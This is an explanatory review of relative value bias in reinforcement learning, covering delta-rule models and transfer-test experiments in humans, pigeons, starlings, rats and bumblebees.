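# Why people and animals prefer options that paid relatively well before over options that pay more

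## What does it mean to prefer an option because it paid better before?

People and animals often prefer an option that was the best of a poor set to one that was the worst of a rich set, even though the second option gives more reward. This preference is called a relative value bias. It departs from what the simplest theories of reinforcement learning predict. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. A learner, which may be a person, a bird or a computer program, picks one of several options, sees what reward it gives and uses the result to choose better next time. The simplest theories predict that, with enough experience, the learner comes to prefer the option that gives the most reward.

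Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, give the example of a wine drinker who has mostly drunk a middling wine alongside very poor ones, and a top wine alongside other very good ones. In a new restaurant that serves both, the drinker may order the middling wine. Nothing on the new wine list explains that choice, so its cause must lie in how the drinker learned the wines' values earlier. By contrast, *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* describes a customer who enjoys a scoop of chocolate ice cream less on finding that the cart also sells pistachio, a better alternative that is in plain view.

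### How a learner estimates what an option pays

In the standard toy problem, a player chooses among slot machines, each with its own unknown payout rate. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines an option's value as its expected reward, the average it would pay over a very large number of tries. An option that pays one point on 60% of trials and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.6 points. This is its absolute value, which doesn't depend on what other options are available.

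The player has to estimate it from experience, and the usual formula for doing so is the delta rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the current estimate and r is the reward that has just arrived. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, positive when the option paid more than expected and negative when it paid less. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new reward. Here is a learner with α = 0.2 and a starting estimate of zero, trying an option that happens to pay on three trials out of five:

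| Trial | Reward | Estimate before | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.29 | +0.71 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.34 |

After five trials the estimate is still far below 0.6 because the starting value keeps a weight of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about a third. With more trials that weight shrinks and the estimate climbs to around 0.6, but it never settles there. Sutton and Barto show that a constant learning rate produces a weighted average in which recent rewards count most. The latest reward has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. A lucky or unlucky run therefore always moves the estimate a little, but the same weighting lets the learner follow an option whose payoff changes.

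Estimates alone do not choose anything, so the learner also needs a rule that turns them into choices. Always taking the highest estimate sounds sensible but works badly. Sutton and Barto simulated 2,000 problems with ten options each, and a learner that chose this way found the best option in only about a third of them, because a few disappointing early samples put it off for good. Models of human choice mostly use a softer rule, called softmax, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out for beginners. With two options, B and C, it reads:

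P(choose B) = exp(βQ_B) / [exp(βQ_B) + exp(βQ_C)]

The number β controls how strictly choices follow the estimates. At β = 0 the learner chooses at random, and at very high β it nearly always chooses the option with the higher estimate. If the estimates are 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, a learner with β = 5 chooses B 73% of the time.

### Two contexts, then new pairs

Experiments on relative value have two stages. In the learning phase, participants choose repeatedly within fixed sets of options, called contexts. The options are usually abstract symbols on a screen. In the transfer test, the experimenter pairs options from different sets, which have never appeared together.

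An invented example has two contexts. In the rich context, option A gives a reward on 90% of trials and B on 60%. In the poor context, C gives a reward on 40% of trials and D on 10%. Learners choose between A and B on some trials and between C and D on others, in mixed order, until they reliably pick A and C. The critical test is then a choice between B and C.

A learner of absolute values will usually favour B, because its estimates hover around 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, and the delta rule ignores which options B and C appeared with during learning. The estimates fluctuate, however, and with α = 0.1, chance would leave them in the wrong order for roughly one learner in ten. A single person choosing C therefore proves little, so experimenters look for a tendency across many people.

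Now suppose that the learner stores relative values, meaning how well each option did compared with the others in its context. The rich context gives a reward on 75% of trials on average, so A is 15 percentage points above average and B is 15 below. The poor context averages 25%, so C is 15 points above and D is 15 below. This learner favours C over B, which is the preference to be explained, and with β = 5 it picks C 82% of the time. Each time it does, it gives up a fifth of a reward on average.

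The learning phase could never have revealed the difference. A beats B by 0.3 whether the learner stores 0.9 and 0.6 or +0.15 and −0.15, and softmax responds only to the gap. Both learners pick A equally often. They part ways only when options from different contexts meet:

| New pair | Absolute values favour | Relative values favour |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | neither |
| A and D | A | A |
| B and C | B | C |
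| B and D | B | neither |

B against C is the only pair where the two learners prefer different options. The ties are weaker evidence, because a participant confused by the sudden change of pairs will also choose at random.

### Other ways to have paid better before

In the critical test, C "paid better before" in the sense that it did better than the option beside it. The phrase can also describe other histories, some of which produce similar choices for different reasons. Pompilio and Kacelnik note in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* that animal behaviour researchers have used labels such as "sunk costs" and "work ethics" for preferences that depend on an option's history as well as its payoff.

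An animal may prefer an option that it learned about when its need was greater. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, the birds preferred the coloured key that had fed them when they were hungrier, although both keys gave identical food. That key had paid better relative to the birds' own condition, so no rival option has to be present during learning.

An option may also have delivered more rewards in total. One that gives a reward on 60% of 100 choices yields 60 rewards, while one that gives a reward on 80% of 50 choices yields 40. The delta rule tracks the average and would favour the second option, but Don, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning reward frequency over reward probability*, found that models of accumulated reward predicted people's choices better than the delta rule did. This matters for the critical test because someone who mostly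 picked the better option of each pair can easily have collected more rewards from C than from B.

Finally, an option may once have paid more than it does now. Ordinary delta-rule learning is enough to explain why a learner keeps choosing such an option for a while. Suppose an option has long paid 10 points and drops permanently to 4, while a rival pays a steady 6. With α = 0.1, the learner's estimate after n more choices is 4 + 6 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 6.09 after ten choices and 5.88 after eleven. A learner that always takes the option with the higher estimate therefore switches after eleven poor choices, having earned 22 fewer points than the rival would have paid. With α = 0.3, it switches after four. A learner that kept a plain average of all past payments would be much slower. After 50 payments of 10 points, it would need about a hundred payments of 4 before its estimate fell below 6.

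Real learners lag too. When the better and worse options swapped places in *Changes of Attention during Value-Based Reversal Learning Are Tracked by N2pc*, people took 12.5 trials on average to learn the new rule. Some of this lag goes beyond what a delta rule would produce. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022), 525 people chose 100 times between a sure 250 points and a gamble for 500 or nothing. The chance of winning the gamble rose by one percentage point per trial for some participants and fell by one point for others. People followed the worsening gamble closely, but they were slow to take up the improving one after it had become the better bet, even when they could see what it would have paid. With that information, a plain delta rule would lag about equally in both directions. Mice show a related habit. In *Dorsal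 prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, the side that paid 80% of the time switched every so often, and the mice chose largely by repeating their earlier choices.

However, slow unlearning cannot explain a preference for C over B. C pays on 40% of trials throughout and B on 60%, so old estimates would favour B just as recent ones do.

### What the learner sees, and when to look

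Experiments also differ in the feedback they give participants. Partial feedback shows only the outcome of the option they chose, while full feedback also shows what the other option would have paid. This difference can determine whether a preference for C is evidence of relative values.

Suppose each pair comes up 30 times and the learner picks the better option on 24 of those trials. With partial feedback, it samples B six times and C 24 times. If α is 0.1 and every estimate starts at zero, B's estimate reaches 0.28 on average and C's reaches 0.37. The learner prefers C even though it has never compared one payoff with another, because it has not tried B often enough for the effect of the starting value to wear off. If the estimates start at 0.5 instead, B stays ahead. With full feedback, both estimates move on all 30 trials, reaching about 0.57 for B and 0.38 for C, and the false reversal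 disappears.

So a reversal under full feedback is harder to attribute to neglect of B. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) used both kinds of feedback in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* and found a reversal with full feedback. But full feedback doesn't ensure that people attend fully to both outcomes. In one of their experiments, Klein and colleagues found that outcomes of the unchosen option influenced people somewhat less than outcomes of the chosen one.

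Feedback causes a different problem if it continues into the transfer test. B and C now form their own context, in which B is the better option, and even a learner of purely relative values will learn this. If it sees both outcomes and measures each against the average of the new pair, its preference for C will on average be gone after nine trials with α = 0.1, and after three with α = 0.3. From then on, both kinds of learner favour B. Klein and colleagues kept the feedback running, so they based their main analysis on the first transfer trial, when the only values available are those from the learning phase.

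That leaves very little data per person. To get more, Klein and colleagues ran the whole procedure eight times with new symbols in one experiment. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, used the first transfer trial for their simple tests and the first two for fitting models. They also made both top options pay on that first trial so that its feedback would favour neither. Palminteri and colleagues avoided the problem by giving no feedback in the final test, which let them test every possible pair.

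Early choices can also be more revealing because people may change how they decide as unfamiliar pairs keep coming. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, two options paid equally well, but one had a larger advantage over its partner during learning. The first time the two were paired, about 65% of participants chose that one, under both partial and full feedback. Over all four pairings, participants still leaned toward it, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper suggests that relative values stop being a good guide once the old pairs are gone, so participants may have fallen back partly on absolute ones. The evidence for such a shift is thin, since the first-choice and four-choice results come from different statistical tests and both p-values for the four-choice results were below 0.1.

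## Do people choose the option that pays less?

Many people do. In one version of the critical test, 561 people from 11 countries chose between B, worth 2.5 points per try, and C, worth 0.75. They chose B only a third of the time. How strongly people prefer C depends on how the learning phase is arranged, and some people don't prefer it at all.

### From equal pay to lower pay

Klein and colleagues ran three experiments, leading up to one in which people chose the option that paid less. Participants chose between two abstract symbols, and then a coloured frame around each symbol showed its outcome, green for a reward and red for nothing. Thirty people took part in the first experiment. In the second, another 24 did the same task at a slower pace in a brain scanner. In both, each reward from the chosen symbol added three euro cents to the participant's bonus. Each pair of symbols appeared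 30 times, and then the pairs changed without warning.

With the options relabelled to match the earlier example, the tests in all three experiments looked like this:

| Rich context | Poor context | New pairs | Absolute values favour | Relative values favour | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 50% | C 50%, D 30% | A and C; B and D | A; B | neither | no preference |
| A 70%, B 50% (later 80%, 60%) | C 70%, D 20% (later 80%, 30%) | A and C | neither | C | C |
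| A 80%, B 70% | C 60%, D 10% | A and C | A | C | C |

In the top row, A paid 20 percentage points more often than B, and C paid 20 points more often than D, but the rich context (A and B) paid better overall. When A was paired with C, or B with D, people picked the better-paying symbol no more often than chance on the first trial, even though they had just seen A pay on about 70% of trials and C on about 50%. A learner of absolute values with α = 0.1 and β = 5 would choose correctly about 70% of the time, and 30 people making two choices each would usually be enough to distinguish that from chance.

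To rule out confusion, Klein and colleagues introduced new symbols and rearranged the payoffs, as the middle row shows. A and C now paid equally often, but C was paired with a much worse option than A was. People favoured C on the first trial, both outside the scanner (p = 0.0001) and, less decisively, inside it (p = 0.035). They needed up to ten trials of new feedback to become nearly indifferent, and the scanner group still slightly favoured C in the second half of the transfer phase.

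The third experiment, with 21 new participants, tested whether people would still prefer C when it was worse than A, rather than equally good. C gave a reward on 60% of trials and A on 80%, but C had appeared beside a 10% option and A beside a 70% one. People learned to pick the better symbol of each pair over 40 trials. Then, at the first choice between A and C, they preferred C (p = 0.0035), though each choice of C gave them 0.2 fewer rewards on average. Each of the eight rounds ended with ten trials in which A still gave rewards more often than C, so people had several chances to notice that the better symbol from an earlier pair could be the wrong choice. Averaged over all the rounds, they still preferred C.

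This isn't quite the critical test, because A and C had both been the better option of their pairs. The experiment is still informative because C had beaten its partner by 50 percentage points and A by only 10. The drawback of these unequal margins is that people probably chose C more often than A while they were learning, since it is much easier to tell 60% from 10% than 80% from 70%. For example, someone who took C on 36 of its 40 trials and A on 26 of its 40 would have collected about 22 rewards from C and 21 from A, but would have had far more practice at choosing C.

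Klein and colleagues looked for an effect of practice in the first two experiments by testing whether people who had chosen one option more often during learning were also more likely to choose it on the first transfer trial. They found no sign of this for the equal-pay pairs, where the preference for C had appeared (p > 0.26). How well people had learned the pairs by the last five trials also made no difference. The button that people had just pressed made no difference in any of the three experiments. These checks are reassuring, but they could easily have missed a moderate effect because they rest on a single first choice per person for each new pair, in groups of 30 and 24.

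### Ten points or one

Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) ran eight experiments with 100 people each. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reanalysed their data. Every participant learned four pairs of symbols. In each pair, one symbol won on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. A win was worth 10 points in two of the pairs and 1 point in the other two. In the 10-point pairs, the better option (A) was therefore worth an average of 7.5 points per try and the worse option (B) 2.5. In the 1-point pairs, the better option (C) was worth 0.75 and the worse option (D) 0.25. The experiments also had participants choose between B and C, where B was worth more than three times as much as C.

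People chose B over C on only 42% of trials, clearly below chance, though anyone who had kept track of the points should have easily seen that B paid more. They had still learned, since they picked the better option on 69% of learning trials and on 62% of all trials with new pairs.

That 42% is an average over procedures that differed in whether people got full or partial feedback during learning, and in whether each pair's trials came in a block or were mixed with those of other pairs. Some versions also continued the feedback during the test, so the average probably understates the preference people had formed by the end of learning.

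The error tended to be larger in conditions that made learning easier. Full feedback and blocked trials both help people find the better symbol of a pair. The reanalysis fitted a model in which a number between 0 and 1 sets how much the learner cares about having picked the best of the pair, as opposed to the points themselves. This number averaged 0.60 with full feedback and 0.53 with partial feedback, and 0.59 when the pairs came in blocks and 0.52 when they were mixed. People with higher numbers also chose C over B more often (a correlation of 0.46). The comparison is indirect, because the number is estimated from people's choices. The proposed explanation, which is plausible, is that once it is obvious which symbol wins in each pair, people have little reason to keep noticing whether a win brings 1 point or 10.

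The size of the wins also had little influence on learning. People chose the better symbol on 71% of trials in the rich pairs and 67% in the poor ones. If a learner tracked absolute values, its estimates for the two symbols would eventually differ by about 5 points in a rich pair and half a point in a poor one. If it chose by these estimates just consistently enough to pick the better symbol 67% of the time in the poor pairs, it would pick the better symbol more than 99% of the time in the rich ones.

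However, the points create a problem that the earlier experiments did not have. C was worth less than B but gave a win three times as often, so someone who counted wins and ignored their size would prefer C without ever comparing it with D. Counting wins cannot explain Klein and colleagues' third experiment, in which all rewards were the same size and C gave fewer of them. It also cannot explain why people would prefer an option that never wins. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* describes earlier experiments in which people reliably chose an option that gave either nothing or a loss over one that gave either nothing or a gain. The losing option had been the best in its context, and the gaining option had been the worst in its own.

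Practice is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who learn a pair well choose C often and B seldom, so a habit of repeating familiar choices would lead them to choose C over B, just as relative values would.

### The same test in eleven countries

Most participants in earlier studies came from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024) repeated the points task in the United States, Israel, Japan, France, Chile, Argentina, Russia, Iran, China, Morocco and India. They analysed data from 49 to 54 people per country. Local researchers checked by video call that participants were nationals and residents of the country, had gone to school there and spoke its official language as their mother tongue. Nearly everyone had been to university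 and the average age was 24, so the sample was still narrow in education and age.

The team chose the version with full feedback and blocked trials. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same study, describes the procedure. The researchers told participants that a choice could earn 0, 1 or 10 points, and showed the points as numbers on the screen after every choice. Each of the four learning pairs appeared 30 times. Only afterwards were participants told that the same symbols would appear in new pairs, each shown 30 times without feedback. The researchers tied the value of a point to the price of a student lunch to make the stakes similar everywhere.

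Afterwards the same people chose between lotteries with the odds and prizes written on cards. Some of these had exactly the payoffs of the symbols in the transfer test, so the researchers could compare what people preferred after learning with what they preferred after reading:

| Choice | Higher-paying option | Lower-paying option | Took the higher-paying one after learning | Took it when described |
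|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 10 points at 75% | 1 point at 25% | 70% | 90% |
| A or C | 10 points at 75% | 1 point at 75% | 56% | 90% |
| B or C | 10 points at 25% | 1 point at 75% | 33% | 60% |

In the critical test, people chose C over B 67% of the time, although C was the worse option. They chose A over D only slightly more often, 70% of the time, although A was better than D in points, frequency of wins and rank within its old pair.

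A and C won equally often, but a win on A brought ten times as many points. Someone who ignored the size of wins would have chosen between them at random. People chose A slightly but reliably more often than chance, so the points had some effect. On the cards, which showed the points, people chose the larger prize nine times in ten.

Caution about risk probably doesn't explain the preference for C, even though B pays nothing three times out of four. People were somewhat cautious in the lotteries. They chose a sure 10 points over a sure single point on 94% of trials, but when the 10 points came with only a 25% chance, they took the gamble on 53%. Yet the same people preferred B's payoffs to C's when they could read them. Those who avoided risky lotteries also did not clearly discount the 10-point wins more heavily in the learning task (a correlation of 0.08).

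People who learn odds from experience often give rare events too little weight, which would also make B less appealing. Anlló and colleagues argue that this distortion would have to be far larger than experiments usually find to make people prefer A. If people took the points at face value, they would have to give a 25% chance less than a tenth as much weight as a 75% chance, instead of the correct third. People also got full feedback, so they saw B's wins even on trials when they had chosen A.

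Carelessness does not seem to explain the preference for C. The stakes were small, since choosing C on two thirds of 30 trials cost a participant about 35 points, or some 16 euro cents. But people mostly chose well in the lotteries, which used the same points. The team also repeated the analysis without the 124 participants who had ever chosen a lottery that was plainly worse than its alternative, and the remaining 437 showed the same pattern.

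In the learning task, people in every country chose B less often than chance, and no two countries differed significantly. Choices in the lotteries did differ between countries, so the study could detect some differences. But with about 50 people per country, it could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points between two of them. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the preference is common among young, educated people in very different societies than that it is equally strong in all of them. The preference may not be specific to humans. Bordeaux Neurocampus, a French neuroscience centre, describes a study in which both people and rats valued rewards in relative terms.

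### Do people know what the options paid?

Someone who chooses C may remember that B sometimes gave 10 points and still be drawn to C because it used to be the better option, or may have forgotten the numbers and remember only that C was good and B was bad. Choices alone can't show which is true. A researcher would have to ask people how often each symbol paid and how much, then compare their answers with the true figures. *Range-adapting reinforcement learning and memory*, Palminteri's outline of a research project, lists distorted memory of outcomes as a matter to investigate.

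In the lotteries, participants read the payoffs on cards, and their choices were the reverse of those they made in the transfer test. If they had remembered the payoffs accurately and used them in the transfer test, they should have chosen much the same way both times. This suggests that either their memory of the payoffs had faded or they relied on something else, such as a sense of which symbol had been the good one.

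### How many people make the mistake?

People differ widely in how often they choose B over C. In the eight experiments by Bavard and colleagues, the rate averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The spread among participants in the 11-country study was about as wide. Someone who guessed independently on each of 30 trials would usually score within nine points of 50%, so such guessing cannot explain this spread. If the rates followed a bell curve, which is only a rough guide for percentages, about four in ten of Bavard and colleagues' participants and about three in ten in the 11-country study would have chosen B more often than C.

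Those people may not all have learned the options' absolute values. In the multi-country study, all 30 choices between B and C came in one block, without feedback, so a person who picked B on a whim at the start and stuck with it would look like someone who knew that B paid more. Likewise, some of those who always took C may have had no real preference.

Another estimate comes from fitting models to all of each person's choices, including those in the learning trials. In the reanalysis of the eight experiments, a model that simply learns absolute values best described only about 8% of participants. Another 19% best fitted a rule that stores no values and just repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. The remaining 73% or so best fitted one of three models in which what the learner stores about an option depends partly on how it compares with its alternatives. These shares depend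 on which models are compared. Even so, 8% is far below the proportion who chose B more often than C, which suggests that many people who got the critical test right had not learned what the options were worth.

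## Do other animals show the same preference?

Pigeons, starlings, rats and bumblebees all tend to choose C over B when the two pay the same. Rats and bumblebees have also chosen C when it paid less. The human experiments left open whether learners prefer C only because they have had more practice at choosing it. Researchers can check this in animals because they can control how often an animal samples each option.

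### Pigeons and trained pecking

The main objection to Belke's 1992 pigeon experiment, which inspired much of the later animal work, concerns practice. *Value transfer in concurrent-schedule discriminations by pigeons* (Zentall, Weaver and Sherburne, 1996) describes the experiment's design. The birds pecked lit keys for food, and the first peck after an unpredictable wait delivered it. The wait averaged 20 seconds on key A and 40 on key B in the rich context, and 40 on key C and 80 on key D in the poor one. Belke then lit B and C together. Although both keys had the same average wait, the pigeons preferred C by about four to one.

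Zentall and colleagues objected that the birds had simply learned to peck C. Pigeons on such schedules divide their pecks between two keys roughly in proportion to the food each provides. Belke's birds would therefore have made about two thirds of their pecks to C in its pair, and about one third to B in its pair.

Carried into the test, however, those habits would favour C by only two to one, as Gibbon pointed out in 1995. He proposed that a pigeon keeps deciding whether to stay on a key or switch to the other one. It makes this decision more often when the pair as a whole gives more food, and its chance of switching equals the other key's share of that food. So:

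time on a key = 1 / (decisions per second × chance of switching)

In Belke's rich context, food became available at a rate of 1/20 + 1/40 = 3/40 per second, and A supplied two thirds of it. The formula therefore predicts that a bird stays on B for 1 / (3/40 × 2/3) = 20 seconds. The poor context provided food at half that rate, and D supplied a third of it, so the predicted stay on C is 1 / (3/80 × 1/3) = 80 seconds. These times give the four-to-one ratio even though the bird never compares B with C and only leaves B sooner. The formula also predicts a stay of only 40 seconds on A, so pigeons should favour C over A, although A provides food twice as often. Gibbon found that they did, much as the people in Klein and colleagues' third experiment passed over the more rewarding A.

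Zentall and colleagues then trained eight pigeons on a different arrangement, in which the two keys to be compared had both been the worse of their pairs. A had a 20-second schedule and C a 40-second one, while B and D both had 80-second schedules. All the explanations so far predict that the birds will choose D over B:

- If pigeons learn relative values, B should suffer more by comparison, because its neighbour was richer.
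- If they repeat trained habits, they should favour D, since B had received only 40% of the pecks that they gave to B and D in training.
- Gibbon's formula gives B 20 seconds and D 40.

The birds did the opposite. On the first day of testing they made an average of 258 pecks at B and 87 at D.

Zentall and colleagues call this value transfer. In their view, B becomes a signal for the rich key beside it and gains some of that key's value. To test this, they stopped rewarding pecks at A for half the birds and at C for the other half, until the birds stopped pecking that key. In a new test between B and D, the birds no longer rewarded for A gave B 38% of their pecks, while those no longer rewarded for C gave it 68%. B's appeal therefore seems to have come from A. Dorrance, Kaiser and Zentall (1998) found the same preference for the key shown beside a richer one in four more pigeon experiments,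 though Aitken (1999), in *Alternative accounts are preferable to value transfer theory*, argued that other explanations fit those results better.

Value transfer cannot explain why Belke's pigeons preferred C, because it would have made B more attractive. If it occurred in his experiment, something else had a stronger effect. Zentall and colleagues think this was mainly the trained pecking, though they accept that Gibbon's switching rule may have contributed. Their own results contradict that rule in two ways, since it also predicts that their birds would spend equal time on A and C, and the birds gave A about three quarters of their pecks. Belke's birds may still have been choosing by relative value, but his design cannot separate that from habit.

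### Starlings that knew how long they would wait

One way to prevent such habits is to give the animal no choices while it learns. Pompilio and Kacelnik did this with starlings in *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice* (2010). They presented one option at a time, and the bird pecked it and waited for food. The options differed in how long the wait was, with shorter waits being better. A context was a period in which either of two options might appear. In one context, A took 5 seconds and B took 10, and in the other, C took 10 seconds and D took 20.

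Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, describe the three tests that followed:

| Test | Choice | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (10 s) or C (10 s) | rank only | C |
| 2 | A (5 s) or C (10 s) | delay only | A |
| 3 | B (10 s) or C (14 s) | B was faster, C had ranked higher | no preference |

For the third test, Pompilio and Kacelnik trained the starlings with delays of 14 seconds for C and 28 for D. The birds preferred a 10-second option to a 14-second one when they met both in the same context, which showed that they could tell the delays apart. When they had learned about the two in separate contexts, that preference disappeared. Having been the better option of its pair made up for C's 40% longer wait, but did not make the birds prefer it.

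In the first test, the starlings preferred C to B even though they accurately expected both to deliver food after 10 seconds. Their pecking showed this on occasional trials when the key stayed lit but no food came. A starling pecks fastest at about the time it expects food, and the peaks for B and C both fell at 10 seconds. This rules out a simpler explanation, that the birds remembered C's delay as shorter than it was because they had met it alongside a 20-second option, and B's as longer because they had met it alongside a 5-second one.

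In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) repeated the first two tests with wild-caught starlings. The seven birds that finished the experiment chose C over the equally fast B 70% of the time, and each bird chose C more often than B. They chose A over C 80% of the time. Pecking patterns during the foodless trials again did not differ reliably between B and C (p = 0.289), although they differed between every other pair of options. The researchers also adjusted the pauses between trials so that food came at the same rate in both contexts, because greater hunger in the poor context might otherwise have made C more attractive.

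When an option appeared alone, the starlings responded faster to C than to B. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated a race in which each option drew one of its own response times at random and the faster one won. C beat B in 70.3% of the simulated races, almost exactly as often as the birds chose C over B. The simulation was much less accurate for A against C, predicting that the birds would choose A 62% of the time when they actually chose it 80% of the time. Still, it suggests that the birds already valued C more than B before they had to choose between them, so their preference did not depend on comparing the two at that moment.

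Training continued throughout these tests, and only 16 of up to 176 daily trials were choice trials. The birds therefore kept experiencing B as the slower option in its pair and C as the faster option in its pair. In most human experiments, the old pairs stop or become rare once the test begins, so there is less to sustain a preference.

### Rats and people on the same task

Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues designed parallel tasks for rats and people, which they published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The options were striped patterns on coloured backgrounds. People earned points worth 1.2 pence each, and rats earned food. Every reward was the same size, so only its probability varied. Three experiments used different sets of probabilities, each with a new group of 24 people. The *Supplemental Tables* to the preprint of the paper, *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning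 in Humans and Rats*, give the share of choices that went to B rather than C:

| A, B, C, D | People, first trial | People, all trials | Rats, first session | Rats, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 50%, 50%, 0% | 17% | 28% | 30% | 30% |
| 100%, 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 27% | 46% | 33% | 39% |
| 87.5%, 50%, 50%, 12.5% | 30% | 44% | 36% | 37% |

The middle row is the critical test. B paid 25 percentage points more often than C, yet at first people chose C on 73% of trials and rats on 67%. Neither species chose C noticeably faster than B, so hasty mistakes are an unlikely cause.

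People saw the outcome of each option they chose in the transfer test, and they quickly began choosing B more often in all three experiments. Over the whole test, only the group in the top row reliably preferred C. The rats adjusted more slowly. In the middle row, their choices of B rose over ten sessions but still averaged 39%, well below chance. In the other two rows, their choices barely changed.

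Rats and people also differed on other new pairs. In the middle set, rats chose A exactly half the time in their first session, although A paid every time and C paid on only 37.5% of trials. People chose A 64% of the time. Rats chose B, which paid on 62.5% of trials, over D, which never paid, 69% of the time. People chose B 47% of the time, no better than guessing, though they had seen D fail to pay every time it appeared. So rats had kept some information about the worse options and people about the better ones, and neither species behaved as if it stored only relative or only absolute values. According to Bordeaux Neurocampus, the model that best fitted both species measures each outcome against the average reward of its context.

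At the end, people used a slider to estimate how often each option had paid. Their ratings bear on a question that the 11-country study didn't answer, which is whether people who choose C still remember what B paid. In the first set, where B and C had paid equally, people rated B about 19 percentage points lower. In the middle set, they rated C about 2 points higher, although B had paid 25 points more often. The third set showed no reliable distortion. People gave these ratings after the transfer test, whose feedback could have corrected them. However, the ratings may not be a pure measure of memory, since someone unsure of a number might infer it from having just chosen C repeatedly. Even so, they contrast with the starlings' pecks, which showed accurate expectations alongside a similar preference.

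### When people learn the way the rats did

An important difference between the tasks is that people chose between two options throughout the learning phase and saw both outcomes, while rats mostly saw one option at a time and learned what it paid. Rats occasionally chose between two options, but got no feedback on those choices. People also learned far better, picking the better option of each pair on 92–99% of trials, compared with 68–78% for rats.

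Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments in which 144 people learned in the same way as the rats, through a procedure called forced sampling. In each block, eight trials showed a single symbol and its outcome, and a ninth offered a choice without feedback. People saw each symbol with its outcome 32 times, so they received as much information as the earlier groups had. The researchers also shortened the instructions and did not mention collecting as many points as possible.

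Forced sampling largely removes the problem of unequal practice, because people saw the outcomes of B and C equally often. The learning phase also included only 32 choices, spread over four pairs of symbols. In the first set, B and C paid the same, so people had no reason to expect more from C, but they chose B on only 24% of first trials. In the third set they chose B on 40% of first trials, which was also reliably below chance.

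With B at 62.5% and C at 37.5%, however, the preference for C disappeared. People chose B on 51% of first trials, with a confidence interval from 42% to 61%, and on 64% over the whole test. C's higher rank could lead people to prefer it when the two options paid the same, but not when B paid clearly more. The starlings had shown much the same pattern with delays.

Boredom could have contributed, since participants complained that the learning phase was too long or "soporific", and in two of the three experiments they chose less accurately during learning than the earlier groups had. But in the experiment where the preference vanished, accuracy was only about 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers changed both how outcomes were shown and the instructions, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Seeing both outcomes side by side may encourage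 people to compare them, or instructions about winning points may have led the earlier groups to concentrate on finding the better option of each pair.

This makes the rats' preference for C in the middle set more striking. They too had sampled B and C one at a time, and B had given them more food, so they would have preferred B if they had chosen by adding up past rewards. When the two species learned in the most similar way, rats preferred the worse option and people did not. The species may really differ, but the rats also trained over some 20 sessions, while the people finished the whole experiment in about half an hour.

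### Bumblebees and memory for rank

The evidence suggests that bumblebees may retain only an option's rank in memory. In *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options when comparing memories* (2022), Solvi, Zhou and colleagues trained bees on artificial flowers of different colours holding sugar water of different strengths. In each of the first three experiments, 40 bees learned one pair of colours and then another. Bees soon began to land on the weaker flowers without drinking, so the researchers replaced some of the sweeter flowers with weaker ones until the bees had drunk equally often from both. The researchers then offered each bee two colours it had never seen together, with only plain water in the flowers, and counted its visits for two minutes.

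| Experiment | Rich pair (A, B) | Poor pair (C, D) | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45%, 30% sugar | 30%, 20% | B or C | C |
| 2 | 45%, 30% | 15%, 10% | B or C | C |
| 3 | 45%, 30% | 30%, 5% | A or C | no preference |

In the second experiment, the bees preferred C even though it had been only half as sweet as B. The third experiment tested whether bees remember how much sweeter a flower was than its partner or only that it was sweeter. C had been six times as sweet as its partner, and A only one and a half times as sweet as its own. Bees that remembered the size of the advantage should choose C, while bees that remembered sweetness itself should choose A. The bees preferred neither flower, as expected if they remembered only that each had been the better of its pair.

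The preferences were slight, however. Solvi and colleagues report confidence intervals from a statistical model. If these are in log-odds, the usual scale for such a model, the intervals for how often the bees chose C are 52–59% in the first experiment and 52–57% in the second. In the third, the bees stayed within about four percentage points of an even split. Rank clearly had some influence on the bees' choices, but most of the variation had other causes.

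The bees may also have remembered sweetness, with the effect hidden by the ranking. A fourth experiment tested this by removing the ranking. Twenty bees learned about a 45% flower and a 30% flower separately, an hour apart, and chose between them an hour later. They showed no preference. On the same reading of the intervals, though, this result is compatible with up to 56% of choices going to the sweeter flower, about as strong a preference as rank had produced. A strong memory for sweetness is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

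Bees must remember a flower's sweetness at least briefly to rank it. In the fifth experiment, ten bees encountered the same two levels of sweetness on alternating visits to the arena, minutes apart, and afterwards preferred the sweeter flower. Solvi and colleagues conclude that bees can compare sweetness over minutes but not over an hour.

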